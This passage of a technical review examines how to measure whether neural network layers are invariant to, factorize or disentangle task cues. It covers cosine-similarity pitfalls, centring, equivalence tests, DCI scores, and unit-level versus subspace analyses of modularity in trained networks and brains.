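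contribution of dimension i = uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|)

In the ten-unit example, the nine constant units contribute 0.86 of the 0.89 total, and the unit that responded to the cue contributes only 0.03.

Timkey and van Schijndel applied the calculation to four language models with 768 dimensions per layer, using 500,000 random pairs of words (or parts of words) from Wikipedia. In two layers of a model called XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged close to zero. When they left out that layer's dominant dimension, the new cosines accounted for only 3% of the variance in the old ones, so a different set of pairs now counted as similar. But setting the dominant dimension to zero inside XLNet barely altered the model's predictions.

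A constant background also affects comparisons between groups of activations. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m, into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after they subtracted the overall mean. In the vision model DinoV2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. Unrelated clusters had looked moderately similar before the subtraction only because they all lay in the same direction from zero.

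However, cosine similarity works well in some networks. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested how well nineteen similarity measures ranked pairs of sentences by their known similarity, using nineteen encoders, which are models that turn a sentence into a vector. In the ten encoders that spread their variance over many directions, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation by only 0.001 on average. In the nine whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, the average gain was 0.055. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one dimension and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

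Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance from the concentrated encoders. This eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. On the evenly spread encoders, the same step made cosine slightly worse because those directions held useful information. In a small network trained on two cues, the direction with the most variance may well represent one of the cues, so researchers should not remove it routinely.

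The offset can also matter little. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* describes subtracting the mean activity from layers of separately trained image classifiers. This made the similarities between images more consistent across networks, but the improvement was small. Zhang and colleagues could measure whether an offset is a serious problem in their networks using only the activations they already recorded.

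### Constant and rescaled activity

A layer whose output never changes scores 1 for every cue. It would also score 1 if the researcher replaced the red circle with a blue triangle, so its score is not evidence that it holds the structure that all tasks share. A layer that does hold this structure should stay the same when the cue changes but still respond to the stimulus. Researchers cannot distinguish these two layers using only the cosines for cue changes.

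A layer also scores 1 if all its activations double, because the cosine depends on a vector's direction and not its length. Ignoring length did no harm in Parupudi's comparison. The alternatives kept their advantage when every vector had the same length, and the one measure that used length directly was the worst of the nineteen. But those tests concerned the meaning of sentences. A gate multiplies activations, so changing their strength is one of the most direct effects it can have. If a cue change doubled every value in a gate, the signal passing through would also double, which could push the next layer's sigmoid units into a different part of their range, but the gate's similarity score would still be 1.

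### Better ways to score the change

The simplest fix is to compare the activity for each stimulus under the two cues, then average the scores. Subtracting each unit's mean activity (centring) removes the offset. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses both steps in an analysis of language models. It centres the vectors because otherwise "the shared offset would dominate every similarity", then takes the cosine for each item before averaging. The order matters here as well, because in the first example, averaging over the stimuli and then centring would leave a vector of zeros, which has no direction and therefore no cosine.

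The mean should come from many tasks and stimuli, not just the two conditions being compared. Even then, a centred score depends on which conditions went into the mean. Garrido and colleagues simulated brain responses to faces and houses in two halves of an experiment. The face patterns correlated at 0.7 between the halves, and every other pair at about 0.3. After centring, the correlations for faces and for houses became equal and positive, while the correlation between faces and houses became negative. The subtraction produced this negative correlation, which is not evidence that faces and houses had opposite effects.

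For this reason, Garrido and colleagues advise researchers to leave the data uncentred where they can. They make exceptions when all conditions are extremely similar or when researchers want to compare the size of correlations between brain regions. Comparing cue sensitivity across layers resembles the second exception, and high cosines throughout a layer would fall under the first. Reporting both centred and uncentred scores would be sensible.

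To detect a constant layer or a change in strength, the researcher has to scale the change in the layer's activity by the spread of that activity. The total Sobol index does this for a whole layer by adding up the variance that the cue produces in each unit and dividing by the total variance of all the units. The next table applies these measures to the examples. The last row uses a layer that holds (0.4, 0) for left and (0, 0.4) for right under one cue, and twice those values under the other.

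| Example | Cosine of averaged activity | Average cosine per stimulus | Average centred cosine per stimulus | Total index for the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attended feature as (x, 1 − x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ten units, one changes | 0.89 | 0.89 | −1 | 1 |
| Constant layer | 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Activity doubles | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The undefined results are useful because they show that the layer has no variation to analyse. The −1 and the 1 in the ten-unit row are automatic because only the cue varies in that example, and a tiny change would produce the same values. A similar limitation applies to halves A and B because they receive no stimulus. For them, the mean and the total variance should be calculated across all the tasks in the environment. A half that responds only to the sensory cue would then have a total index of 1 for that cue and 0 for the motor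 cue. The untrained Dense1 described above would have about 0.5 for both, which would show its mixing more clearly than the cosine of 0.97 did.

Centring is not enough when a few units vary far more than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought the cosine closer to human judgements of word similarity in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still drove the differences between scores. Also dividing each dimension by its standard deviation gave the best results overall. Brzozowski and Chung object to this step in language models because the vector passed from layer to layer has no natural set of axes, so rescaling along the stored ones is arbitrary. The objection is weaker for Zhang and colleagues' networks, where each unit applies its own sigmoid. But dividing by the standard deviation gives equal weight to a unit that barely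 changes and one that ranges from 0 to 1, so it can make a trivial change look important.

A researcher can instead train a classifier to recover the cue from the layer's activity. If it can recover the finger cue from half A, then half A is not strictly invariant to that cue, however high the cosine. Multi-4 has only sixteen cue combinations, which a flexible classifier could memorise, so the researcher should test it on combinations left out of its training. If the network has no noise, the classifier can also exploit differences too small to matter. Adding a little noise to the activations, at a level fixed beforehand, would limit this.

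Successful decoding does not show that training put the information there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a classifier predicted whether film reviews were positive with better-than-chance accuracy, using activations from a language model with random weights. It recommends running the same analysis on the same network with random weights. For the cue test, both cues should be easy to recover from both halves of an untrained Dense1. If training has separated them, the finger cue should become harder to recover from half A, and the colour/shape cue from half B.

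An untrained baseline would help with every other score too, and it only requires recording activations before the first training step. Another easy control is to mismatch the stimuli. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports nine similarity measures between networks, each alongside a comparison with an untrained network and one in which the inputs are out of order. In the (x, 1 − x) example, the average cosine for the same stimulus under the two cues is 0.5, and pairing each stimulus with a randomly chosen one also gives 0.5 on average. So after the cue changes, the layer's response to a red circle is, on average, no closer to its earlier response to a red circle than to its earlier response to anything else. Without this control, a score of 0.5 might suggest that half of the representation had survived.

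### How small a change counts as none

Whichever measure the researcher uses, a claim of invariance needs an equivalence test, with limits fixed before looking at the data, as Lakens recommends in *Equivalence Tests* (2017). The test supports equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026). A total index cannot be negative, so only the upper limit matters for the cue test. The sample is the set of 50 trained networks, because running more stimuli through one network makes its own score more precise but doesn't show how much scores vary between networks.

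There is no universal rule for choosing the limit. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle, possibly by making it more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so they propose a limit of 0.1. If the measured change stays within 0.1, acidity is not a sufficient explanation. A researcher could set the limit for half B the same way, by measuring how far its activity must move before the network selects the wrong finger and choosing a limit well below that.

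The same similarity cutoff may not suit every layer, because later layers can amplify a small change. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) reports that removing one layer of the language model OLMo lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets, even though the layer's output pointed in almost the same direction as its input. The paper's cosines compare a layer's input with its output, whereas a cue-sensitivity test compares the layer's activity under two cues. Even so, a cutoff such as "above 0.95 counts as unchanged" would be just as hard to defend in a cue-sensitivity test without checking how the remaining change affects the answer.

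## Ignored, separated or mixed: what "disentangled" can mean

Even a well-calibrated sensitivity score measures only how far a layer's activity moves when a cue changes, not the direction it moves in. That direction determines whether the movement interferes with anything else in the layer.

Suppose a layer has two units, and switching the first cue from colour to shape lowers unit 1 by 0.4. The layer could treat the finger cue in three ways (the numbers are again invented):

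| Cues | Finger cue dropped | Finger cue separated | Finger cue mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour, index finger | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shape, index finger | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Colour, middle finger | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.5) |
| Shape, middle finger | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the separated code, unit 2 encodes which finger the network has to use, and unit 1 encodes the relevant feature regardless of the finger. In the mixed code, both cues change unit 1's activity. Shape with the middle finger then produces the same activity as colour with the index finger, so a later layer that receives only this activity cannot distinguish the two tasks.

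These are examples of invariance, factorization and entanglement. A representation is invariant to a cue if changing only the cue leaves the representation the same. It factorizes the cue if changing the cue moves the representation, but only in directions at right angles to those in which the rest of the input moves it. It entangles the cue with the rest of the input if both move it partly in the same directions. Invariance here describes a network's activity, not its behaviour. A network can judge colour equally well with every finger even if none of its layers is invariant to the finger cue.

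Changing the finger cue moves the activity by 0.4 in both the separated and the mixed code. When colour is the relevant feature, the similarity score is 0.96 for both. When shape is relevant, the scores differ, but only because a cosine also depends on the starting vector. So we can tell from a single sensitivity number that a layer has not dropped a cue, but not whether it keeps the cue separate.

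### Measuring the overlap

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured invariance and factorization separately. They varied features of images, such as the lighting, but the same arithmetic works for cues. It uses three amounts of variance in a layer's activity:

- a is the variance that the cue causes along directions that other inputs also use;
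- b is the variance that the cue causes outside those directions;
- c is the variance that the other inputs cause.

The two measures are

factorization = 1 − a/(a + b)

invariance = 1 − (a + b)/(a + b + c)

The sum a + b is the cue's whole effect on the layer. Invariance depends on how large this effect is compared with everything else, and factorization on how it divides between a and b. If a + b = 2 and c = 8, invariance is 0.8 however the 2 is divided:

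| Code | a | b | c | Invariance | Factorization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Partly mixed | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Fully mixed | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Invariance defined this way is relative. If c rose from 8 to 18, invariance to the cue would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 even though the layer's response to the cue had not changed. In a layer that receives only two cues, such as Dense1, the invariances to the two cues sum to 1 if the cues' effects are additive, so high invariance to one cue means low invariance to the other.

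To find a, the researcher first averages the activity over all settings of the cue. This removes the cue's own effect, so the variation left in the averages comes from the other inputs. The researcher then uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to select enough directions to cover 90% of that variation. The variance that the cue causes within these directions is a, and the variance it causes outside them is b.

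Lindsey and Issa acknowledge that the 90% threshold is arbitrary. After one of the paper's reviewers asked for a measure without arbitrary constants, they added a second version that has none. It uses covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of units varies together. If C is the matrix obtained by varying the cue and O the matrix obtained by varying everything else, then

factorization = 1 − tr(CᵀO) / √(tr(CᵀC) · tr(OᵀO))

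where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The fraction is a cosine between the two matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. Because it compares patterns of change and not the activations themselves, a constant offset does not affect it. For the two-unit layer above, it gives 1 for the separated code and 0 for the mixed one. If the finger cue moved both units equally, at 45 degrees to the effect of the colour/shape cue, it would give 0.5.

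A score of 0 doesn't correspond to "no learned separation" in either version, because random directions in a large space are already nearly at right angles. The untrained Dense1 from the previous section has sixteen units that each mix both cues, and the four sensory cues of Multi-4 differ along three directions. On average, about 3/16 of a random movement across sixteen units falls within three random directions, so the factorization of the motor cue would be around 0.8 before any training. A trained network's score therefore needs comparing with about 0.8 rather than 0.

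### Factorization in trained networks and monkey brains

Lindsey and Issa began with 100 base scenes, each showing an object against a natural background. They varied one parameter at a time: the background, the lighting, the object's pose or the camera's viewpoint. They made ten variants of each scene for each parameter, or 4,000 images in total. To vary pose, they turned, moved and resized the object while keeping everything else fixed, which is a single-cue perturbation applied to a picture. They then ran the images through many vision networks, some trained to name objects and others trained without labels.

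The final layers of the trained networks had higher factorization of all four parameters than an untrained ResNet-50 image classifier. Training typically raised invariance to background and lighting but lowered invariance to pose and viewpoint. Pose and viewpoint then accounted for a larger share of the activity but overlapped less with the other parameters. A researcher who measured only sensitivity might have mistaken the larger response for greater entanglement.

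Lindsey and Issa also compared the networks with twelve datasets from monkeys and humans. Eight contained recordings or scans of visual areas of the brain, and four contained patterns of success and error in recognising objects. Higher factorization correlated with a better match to the data throughout. Invariance to background and lighting did too, but the correlation for invariance to pose and viewpoint was near zero or negative. The results were similar among networks with the ResNet-50 design alone. Factorization and accuracy at naming objects together also predicted the best-matching networks better than accuracy alone.

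These are correlations between networks that differ in many ways. A test on recordings from two areas of the monkey visual system, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), comes closer to isolating factorization. Each image showed one of 64 objects, with varying pose and background. Lindsey and Issa split the response x to an image of object k into the mean response to that object, m, and the deviation from it, x − m. They then rotated only the means:

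x_new = Wm + (x − m)

The matrix W rotates the directions along which objects differ onto the directions along which images of the same object differ. The distances between the means and the spread around each mean stay the same, so invariance does not change. Only the angle between the two kinds of variation changes, which lowers factorization. After the rotation, a decoder identified the objects much less accurately in both areas. This is good evidence that invariance alone does not explain how well a decoder can identify objects from these areas. But a computer applied the rotation after the recording, so the test shows what a decoder needs without establishing what the monkeys' own brains use.

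In the reviews that eLife published with Lindsey and Issa's paper, one reviewer pointed out a problem with the brain comparisons, which fitted each neuron with a weighted sum of network activations. Such a fit can stretch and skew the network's activity freely, so it ignores whether directions are at right angles, which is what factorization measures. Lindsey and Issa then added a comparison based on which pairs of images produce similar activity. It gave broadly the same result, which answers much of the objection.

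The same reviewer found the contrast with invariance uninformative, because earlier work had already shown that these brain areas keep information about pose, and a network that has discarded it will obviously predict them less well. Lindsey and Issa replied that the difference between parameters was not obvious in advance. That seems fair, but the reviewer's point makes factorization's lead over invariance less surprising.

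Dimensionality could also explain the correlation, because networks whose activity varies along more dimensions have more room to keep parameters apart. In a further analysis, adding dimensionality to object-naming accuracy improved predictions of the match to brain data only a little, while adding factorization improved them more.

The reviewers also questioned whether right angles matter for computation. In a simulation with ten two-valued features, Lindsey and Issa varied the angle between the directions for two of them, added random noise and trained a linear classifier to recover each one. Smaller angles made the classifier less accurate, but only when it had few training examples. They expect the advantage of right angles to persist with more training examples in real visual data, which have many more dimensions, but the simulation doesn't test this. A reviewer of the final version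 noted that the study also hasn't shown that training a network for factorization makes it more like a brain.

### One factor per unit

Factorization allows every unit to respond to every cue, as long as the cues are encoded along separate directions. Much of the machine-learning literature uses a stricter definition. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) describe an ideal code in which each factor has its own unit and any remaining units carry no information about the factors. They score three properties. Disentanglement is high if each unit captures at most one factor. Completeness is high if a single unit captures each factor. Informativeness measures how well the units together predict the factors. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) points out that researchers, confusingly, also use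 "disentanglement" for all three together.

The calculation starts by training a predictor for each factor, with the units' activations as its input. The importance of unit i for predicting factor j is Rᵢⱼ, which for a linear predictor is the size of the weight on that unit. With K factors and L units, the scores are

disentanglement of unit i = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

completeness of factor j = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_L Qᵢⱼ, where Qᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rₖⱼ

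P is the share of a unit's importance that goes to each factor, and Q is the share of a factor's importance that comes from each unit. A unit's disentanglement score, calculated from P, is 1 if all its importance goes to one factor and 0 if its importance is spread equally over all factors. A factor's completeness score is calculated from Q in the same way. A unit with 90% of its importance for the feature and 10% for the finger has a disentanglement score of only 0.53. Overall disentanglement is an average over units, weighted by their importance, and overall completeness is an unweighted average over factors.

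Eastwood and Williams reported informativeness as a prediction error, so lower was better. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) reversed the scale so that 1 is best, and the next table does the same. The table compares four codes for two cues, x and y, using linear predictors. The cue x is +1 for colour and −1 for shape, and y is +1 for the index finger and −1 for the middle finger.

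| Activations of the two units | Invariance to finger cue | Factorization of finger cue | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x and y | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + y and x − y | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x + y and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x and 0 | 1 | undefined | 1 | 1 for the feature | 1 for the feature, 0 for the finger |

The first three codes have the same invariance, so a sensitivity test would give the same result for all three. The two definitions of disentanglement give opposite results for the code x + y and x − y. Each cue moves the code along its own direction, so its factorization is perfect. But both units respond equally to both cues, so its disentanglement score is the worst possible. Eastwood and colleagues tested this kind of code on data about a robot arm, mixing seven factors evenly across seven units. A linear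 predictor recovered the factors perfectly, but the measured disentanglement score was only 0.13.

The better definition depends on the purpose. The next layer of a network computes weighted sums, so it can recover x from x + y and x − y about as easily as from a single unit. The per-unit score is therefore too strict for testing whether the network can reuse the feature information with another finger, but it makes more sense for someone who wants to interpret or adjust units one at a time.

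Completeness matters even less for the cue test. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) argue that some factors need several units. An angle stored in one unit jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, but its sine and cosine, stored in two units, change smoothly. The four sensory cues of Multi-4 could likewise occupy four units that carry nothing else, in which case their completeness would be low even though nothing was mixed.

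The scores also depend on the predictor. For images of a teapot with varying colour and orientation, Eastwood and Williams found that a PCA code scored 0.29 for disentanglement with a linear predictor and 0.50 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A code can also score highly despite missing information, as the last row of the table shows. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built a code that had lost nine of ten factors and still scored as perfectly disentangled. The other two scores therefore have to be reported together with informativeness.

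Joshi and colleagues also found that correlated factors lower the disentanglement score even when the code represents them separately. This would affect the poor environment of the cue experiment, where each sensory cue always comes with the same motor cue. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the scores over all sixteen cue combinations, including those left out of training.

There is no agreed definition to settle such differences. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) trained more than 14,000 models and found that the available scores do not always agree on which ones are disentangled. Scores based on changing or fixing one factor can be too high. Carbonneau and colleagues tested one that holds a factor fixed, compares pairs of inputs and trains a classifier to identify that factor. The classifier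 succeeded every time, even when each unit was an equal mixture of two factors, because each factor still left a distinctive pattern across the units. The interventional robustness score, which is related to the cue test, was also high for mixed codes.

### What a layer-by-layer cue test can support

Zhang and colleagues calculated one similarity score for each cue and each layer, with Dense1 divided into halves A and B. This suits a definition that lies between single units and subspaces: parts of the network chosen in advance each carry a different cue. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, give four measures that fit this definition well. They apply to any subspace and the space outside it, so half A can be the subspace for the sensory cue and half B the rest of Dense1. Each uses a classifier:

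- retention is the accuracy in recovering the sensory cue from A, and should be high;
- leakage is the accuracy in recovering the sensory cue from B, and should be low;
- purity is the error in recovering the motor cue from A, and should be high;
- interference is the error in recovering the motor cue from B, and should be low.

These correspond to the four cells of the two-by-two test, except that they concern information rather than the size of a change. Some can succeed while others fail. In the speech model HuBERT, for example, Naowarat and colleagues found that a small subspace could hold the information about speech sounds, separately from the speaker's identity. Information about the speaker was also separate from the sounds, but did not fit in a small subspace.

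If the success pattern in Gate_2 were exact, every unit in A would respond only to the sensory cue and every unit in B only to the motor cue, which would also satisfy the stricter definitions. Dense1 as a whole would then score 1 on both factorization and disentanglement, though its completeness would be low if each cue were spread over several units. A high factorization does not imply the success pattern, since an untrained Dense1 already has a factorization of around 0.8 although its halves do not specialize in different cues.

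However, the measured pattern is only approximate, so it guarantees less. Half A changes a little with the motor cue. If that change lies along the directions that distinguish colour from shape, the factorization within A could be near 0 even though the similarity score is near 1. The change may be too small to matter, but we can't tell from the similarity score.

The test is much weaker as evidence of entanglement. Zhang and colleagues describe MLP_2 as largely entangled because no layer responds to only one cue. But in the middle and rich environments, MLP_2's first hidden layer has to respond to both cues, because the tasks require both. The similarity scores would look much the same whether that layer was factorized or entangled. The results for MLP_2 therefore show that its layers do not specialise, but not whether the cues are mixed within each layer.

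Zhang and colleagues could calculate factorization from the activations they recorded and compare it with that of an untrained MLP_2. Another check is to measure how much changing one factor disrupts the recovery of another. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) did this for image and speech networks in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*. They used cosine similarity to measure invariance but not disentanglement.

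For the cue test, the researcher would train a classifier to recover the colour/shape cue on index-finger trials, then test it on middle-finger trials. In the two-unit layer at the start of this section, the classifier could learn to label a trial "colour" whenever unit 1 is above 0.3. On the middle-finger trials, its accuracy would stay at 100% with the separated code but fall to 50% with the mixed code, where it would label every trial "colour".

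The researcher should also swap the cues and repeat the check, because the disruption may occur in only one direction. In SimCLR, an image network trained without labels, Plachouras and colleagues found that changing a picture's brightness made its colour saturation harder to predict, but changing the saturation had little effect on predictions of brightness. The covariance version of factorization would not detect this asymmetry, because with two factors it gives the same value whichever one is treated as the cue.

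## Where to look for the parts: units, layers or subspaces

A measure of separation also depends on which part of the network the researcher applies it to. Two layers can hold the same information about both cues and be equally useful to the next layer, but if the researcher examines single units, only a layer that keeps each cue in its own unit passes the two-by-two test.

### Rotating a two-unit layer

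Take the code from the previous section in which unit 1 holds x (+1 for colour, −1 for shape) and unit 2 holds y (+1 for the index finger, −1 for the middle finger). Rotating the layer's activity by 45 degrees turns (x, y) into

((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2)

| Cues | Before rotation | After rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour, index finger | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Shape, index finger | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
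| Colour, middle finger | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Shape, middle finger | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Before the rotation, switching from colour to shape lowers unit 1 by 2 and does not change unit 2. After the rotation, it lowers both units by 1.41. Switching from the index to the middle finger now raises unit 1 by 1.41 and lowers unit 2 by the same amount. All four cells of the two-by-two test are therefore "changes", as expected from a mixed code.

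But each cue still moves the activity by a distance of 2, the two movements are still at right angles, and the next layer can recover x and y as weighted sums of the two units. A unit-by-unit test therefore wrongly indicates that the cues are mixed. Scoring the whole layer doesn't help, because the cosine is 0 for either cue, both before and after the rotation. The separation shows up only when the activity is measured along the diagonals. Only the colour/shape cue has an effect along the diagonal through (1, 1), and only the finger cue has an effect along the other.

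In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of rotation on a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an image classifier, which had been trained to recognise scenes. They counted the visual concepts that at least one unit detected. A unit detected a concept if the image regions that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with regions that people had labelled with that concept. Randomly rotating the layer reduced the count by 80%. The rotated layer was just as useful for classification, because the next layer can undo the rotation and produce the same outputs.

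The result partly supports unit-level tests. If concepts lay along arbitrary directions, the rotated units would have detected about as many concepts as the original ones, so training must have aligned many concepts with single units. However, researchers can't assume this happens in every network.

### Three levels of separation

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla search for separate parts at three levels. They apply a matrix Q to a layer's activity h and divide the result, Qh, into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder for everything else. The levels differ in what Q may do:

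- At the unit level, Q only reorders the units, so each unit belongs to one block.
- At the orthogonal level, Q may also rotate the activity, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- At the linear level, Q may also stretch and skew the activity, up to a limit on its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest.

A rotation is enough for the two-unit example above, but not for a layer that holds (x + y, y). In that layer, the colour/shape cue moves only unit 1 and the finger cue moves both units equally. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can place them on separate axes. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers (x, y), and this linear map has a condition number of about 2.6. The covariance measure of factorization is only 0.5 for this layer, so separation at the linear level is a weaker property than factorization.

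Saha and colleagues tested the three levels on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. The networks had 256 units and learned eleven tasks. In one task, Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, DM1, it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues say these two tasks share no computations.

To learn Q, they ranked the units by whether their activity varied more during Anti or during DM1, and assigned the two ends of the ranking to blocks A and B. They attached a linear readout to each block and adjusted Q and the readouts together until block A could produce the correct responses for Anti and block B those for DM1. Because this training can make a good solution worse, they checked the separation every 100 passes and kept the best version. They started the search for a linear map from the rotation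 they had already found.

The test itself is an ablation. At every time step, the researchers transformed the activity with Q, set one block to zero, transformed the activity back and let the network continue. They measured accuracy on 500 new trials of each task and calculated a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, smaller selective drop − larger collateral drop)

A selective drop is the accuracy lost on the task that the ablation should impair, and a collateral drop is the accuracy lost on the other task. The index is high only if both ablations cause large selective drops and small collateral drops.

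| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units, by ranking | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The units in each network apply either softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, or tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, to their weighted sums. In the softplus network, 74% of the units varied mostly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. A score of 0.00 means that removing the chosen units harmed the wrong task at least as much as the right one. A search for a better assignment of units raised the score only to 0.08, so a poor ranking was not the main problem. A researcher who examined only single units would have concluded that the tanh network had no separate parts for the two tasks.

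The softplus scores also show that the search does not always find the best map. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map should do at least as well as the best rotation, but the search found a linear map that scored 0.70 and a rotation that scored 0.73. A low score could therefore mean that the search missed a separation.

Zhang and colleagues used sigmoid units in the cue study. The sigmoid is a tanh curve shifted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the tanh result is the more worrying precedent for interpreting their networks unit by unit. However, sigmoid activations, like softplus activations, are never negative, and the comparison between softplus and tanh doesn't show which property matters.

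Anti and DM1 are whole tasks that never occur on the same trial, whereas the two cues in the cue study act together on every trial. A second experiment by Saha and colleagues is closer to that situation. Ten tanh networks received evidence about motion and colour at the same time, along with a signal for which of the two to report. Here reordering and rotation both scored near zero for every block size tested, and only linear maps separated the two:

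| | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block set to zero | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block set to zero | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The selective drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6 points, which gives an index of about 0.28. This is lower than the 0.47 for Anti and DM1, but a network that guesses between two answers still gets 50%, so the largest possible drop to guessing is 37 points. An index of 0.28 is therefore about three quarters of the maximum for this task.

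The size of the block also matters. In these networks the index rose until each block had 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions, then levelled off. A researcher who allowed only two dimensions for each function would have missed most of the separation.

### Scenes and styles, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues also searched vision and language models, using minimal pairs, inputs that share one property and differ in another. This is close to a single-cue perturbation, except that the property is a picture's content or style rather than a set of digits. For the vision models, they rendered 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. The map had to bring pictures of the same scene together in one block and pictures in the same style together in the other.

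They tested the maps on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles by finding each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio compares how many neighbours share the picture's style in the style block with how many do so in the content block, and the content ratio is the equivalent for scenes. A ratio of 1 means no separation. These are the results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer:

| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
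| --- | --- | --- |
| Reordered units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other vision models gave a similar pattern. The exceptions were the ResNets, where even linear maps left both ratios below 1.3.

For language models, the pairs were sentences with the same meaning in different words, or the same grammar with different content. In GPT-2 XL, the grammar block had no advantage over the meaning block at finding sentences with matching grammar when the map could only reorder units. Its advantage was 0.85 with a rotation and 0.95 with a linear map, on a scale where 1 means the other block never found a match. The meaning block's advantage at finding sentences with matching meaning was 0.00 with reordering, 0.48 with a rotation and 0.79 with a linear map. The smaller Pythia 410M already had some separation with reordering alone, at 0.33 for grammar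 and 0.16 for meaning, so models differ in how closely their functions align with units.

Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning scores may be somewhat inflated because paraphrases often share words. Shared words are less likely to explain the grammar scores, since sentences built on the same template had very few words in common. But none of these tests on pretrained models involved ablation, so they show only how the models arrange information. That is weaker evidence than the damage to task performance in the recurrent networks.

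### Can a flexible search find separation anywhere?

If a researcher can try every possible transformation, success might come from the search rather than the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen with alignment maps, which link parts of a network's activity to the variables of a simple algorithm. To test a map, the researcher replaces the activity that supposedly holds a variable with the corresponding activity from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

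Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map can be any invertible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof needs some further conditions, chiefly that every layer preserves all the information in the input. In one of their experiments, the task was to read about two named people, one of whom gives something to the other, and name the recipient. Using a small neural network as the map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

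Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on examples left out of training, so held-out tests, which the recurrent-network study also used, are not enough to answer the objection. These tests rule out a map that has memorised particular trials, but a powerful map can learn to do the computation itself, and it will then work on new trials too. Restricting the map is more important. When they allowed only linear maps, the fully trained model was the only one that came close to a perfect match.

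Saha and colleagues used only linear maps and ran several controls to check that these were not too flexible. In the motion and colour networks, learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same set of stretches and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled targets. In Swin-Base, random content and style labels gave ratios near 1.

The method also failed to find separate parts in two controls, as it should. DM1 and a delayed version of it share most of their computation, and their index never exceeded 0.06 in either type of network, whatever the settings of the linear map. In the other control, the researchers tried to separate the exact content of a digit's image from the digit's identity. The search found no double dissociation, because the image content determines the identity and the two cannot be independent.

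These controls are good evidence that the separation was present in the activity before the search began. However, for some settings in the vision experiments, the map's condition number reached about 10,000. Such a map can turn a tiny difference in activity into a large one, although the separation also appeared with much lower condition numbers. None of the controls used an untrained network, so they do not show that training produced the separation.

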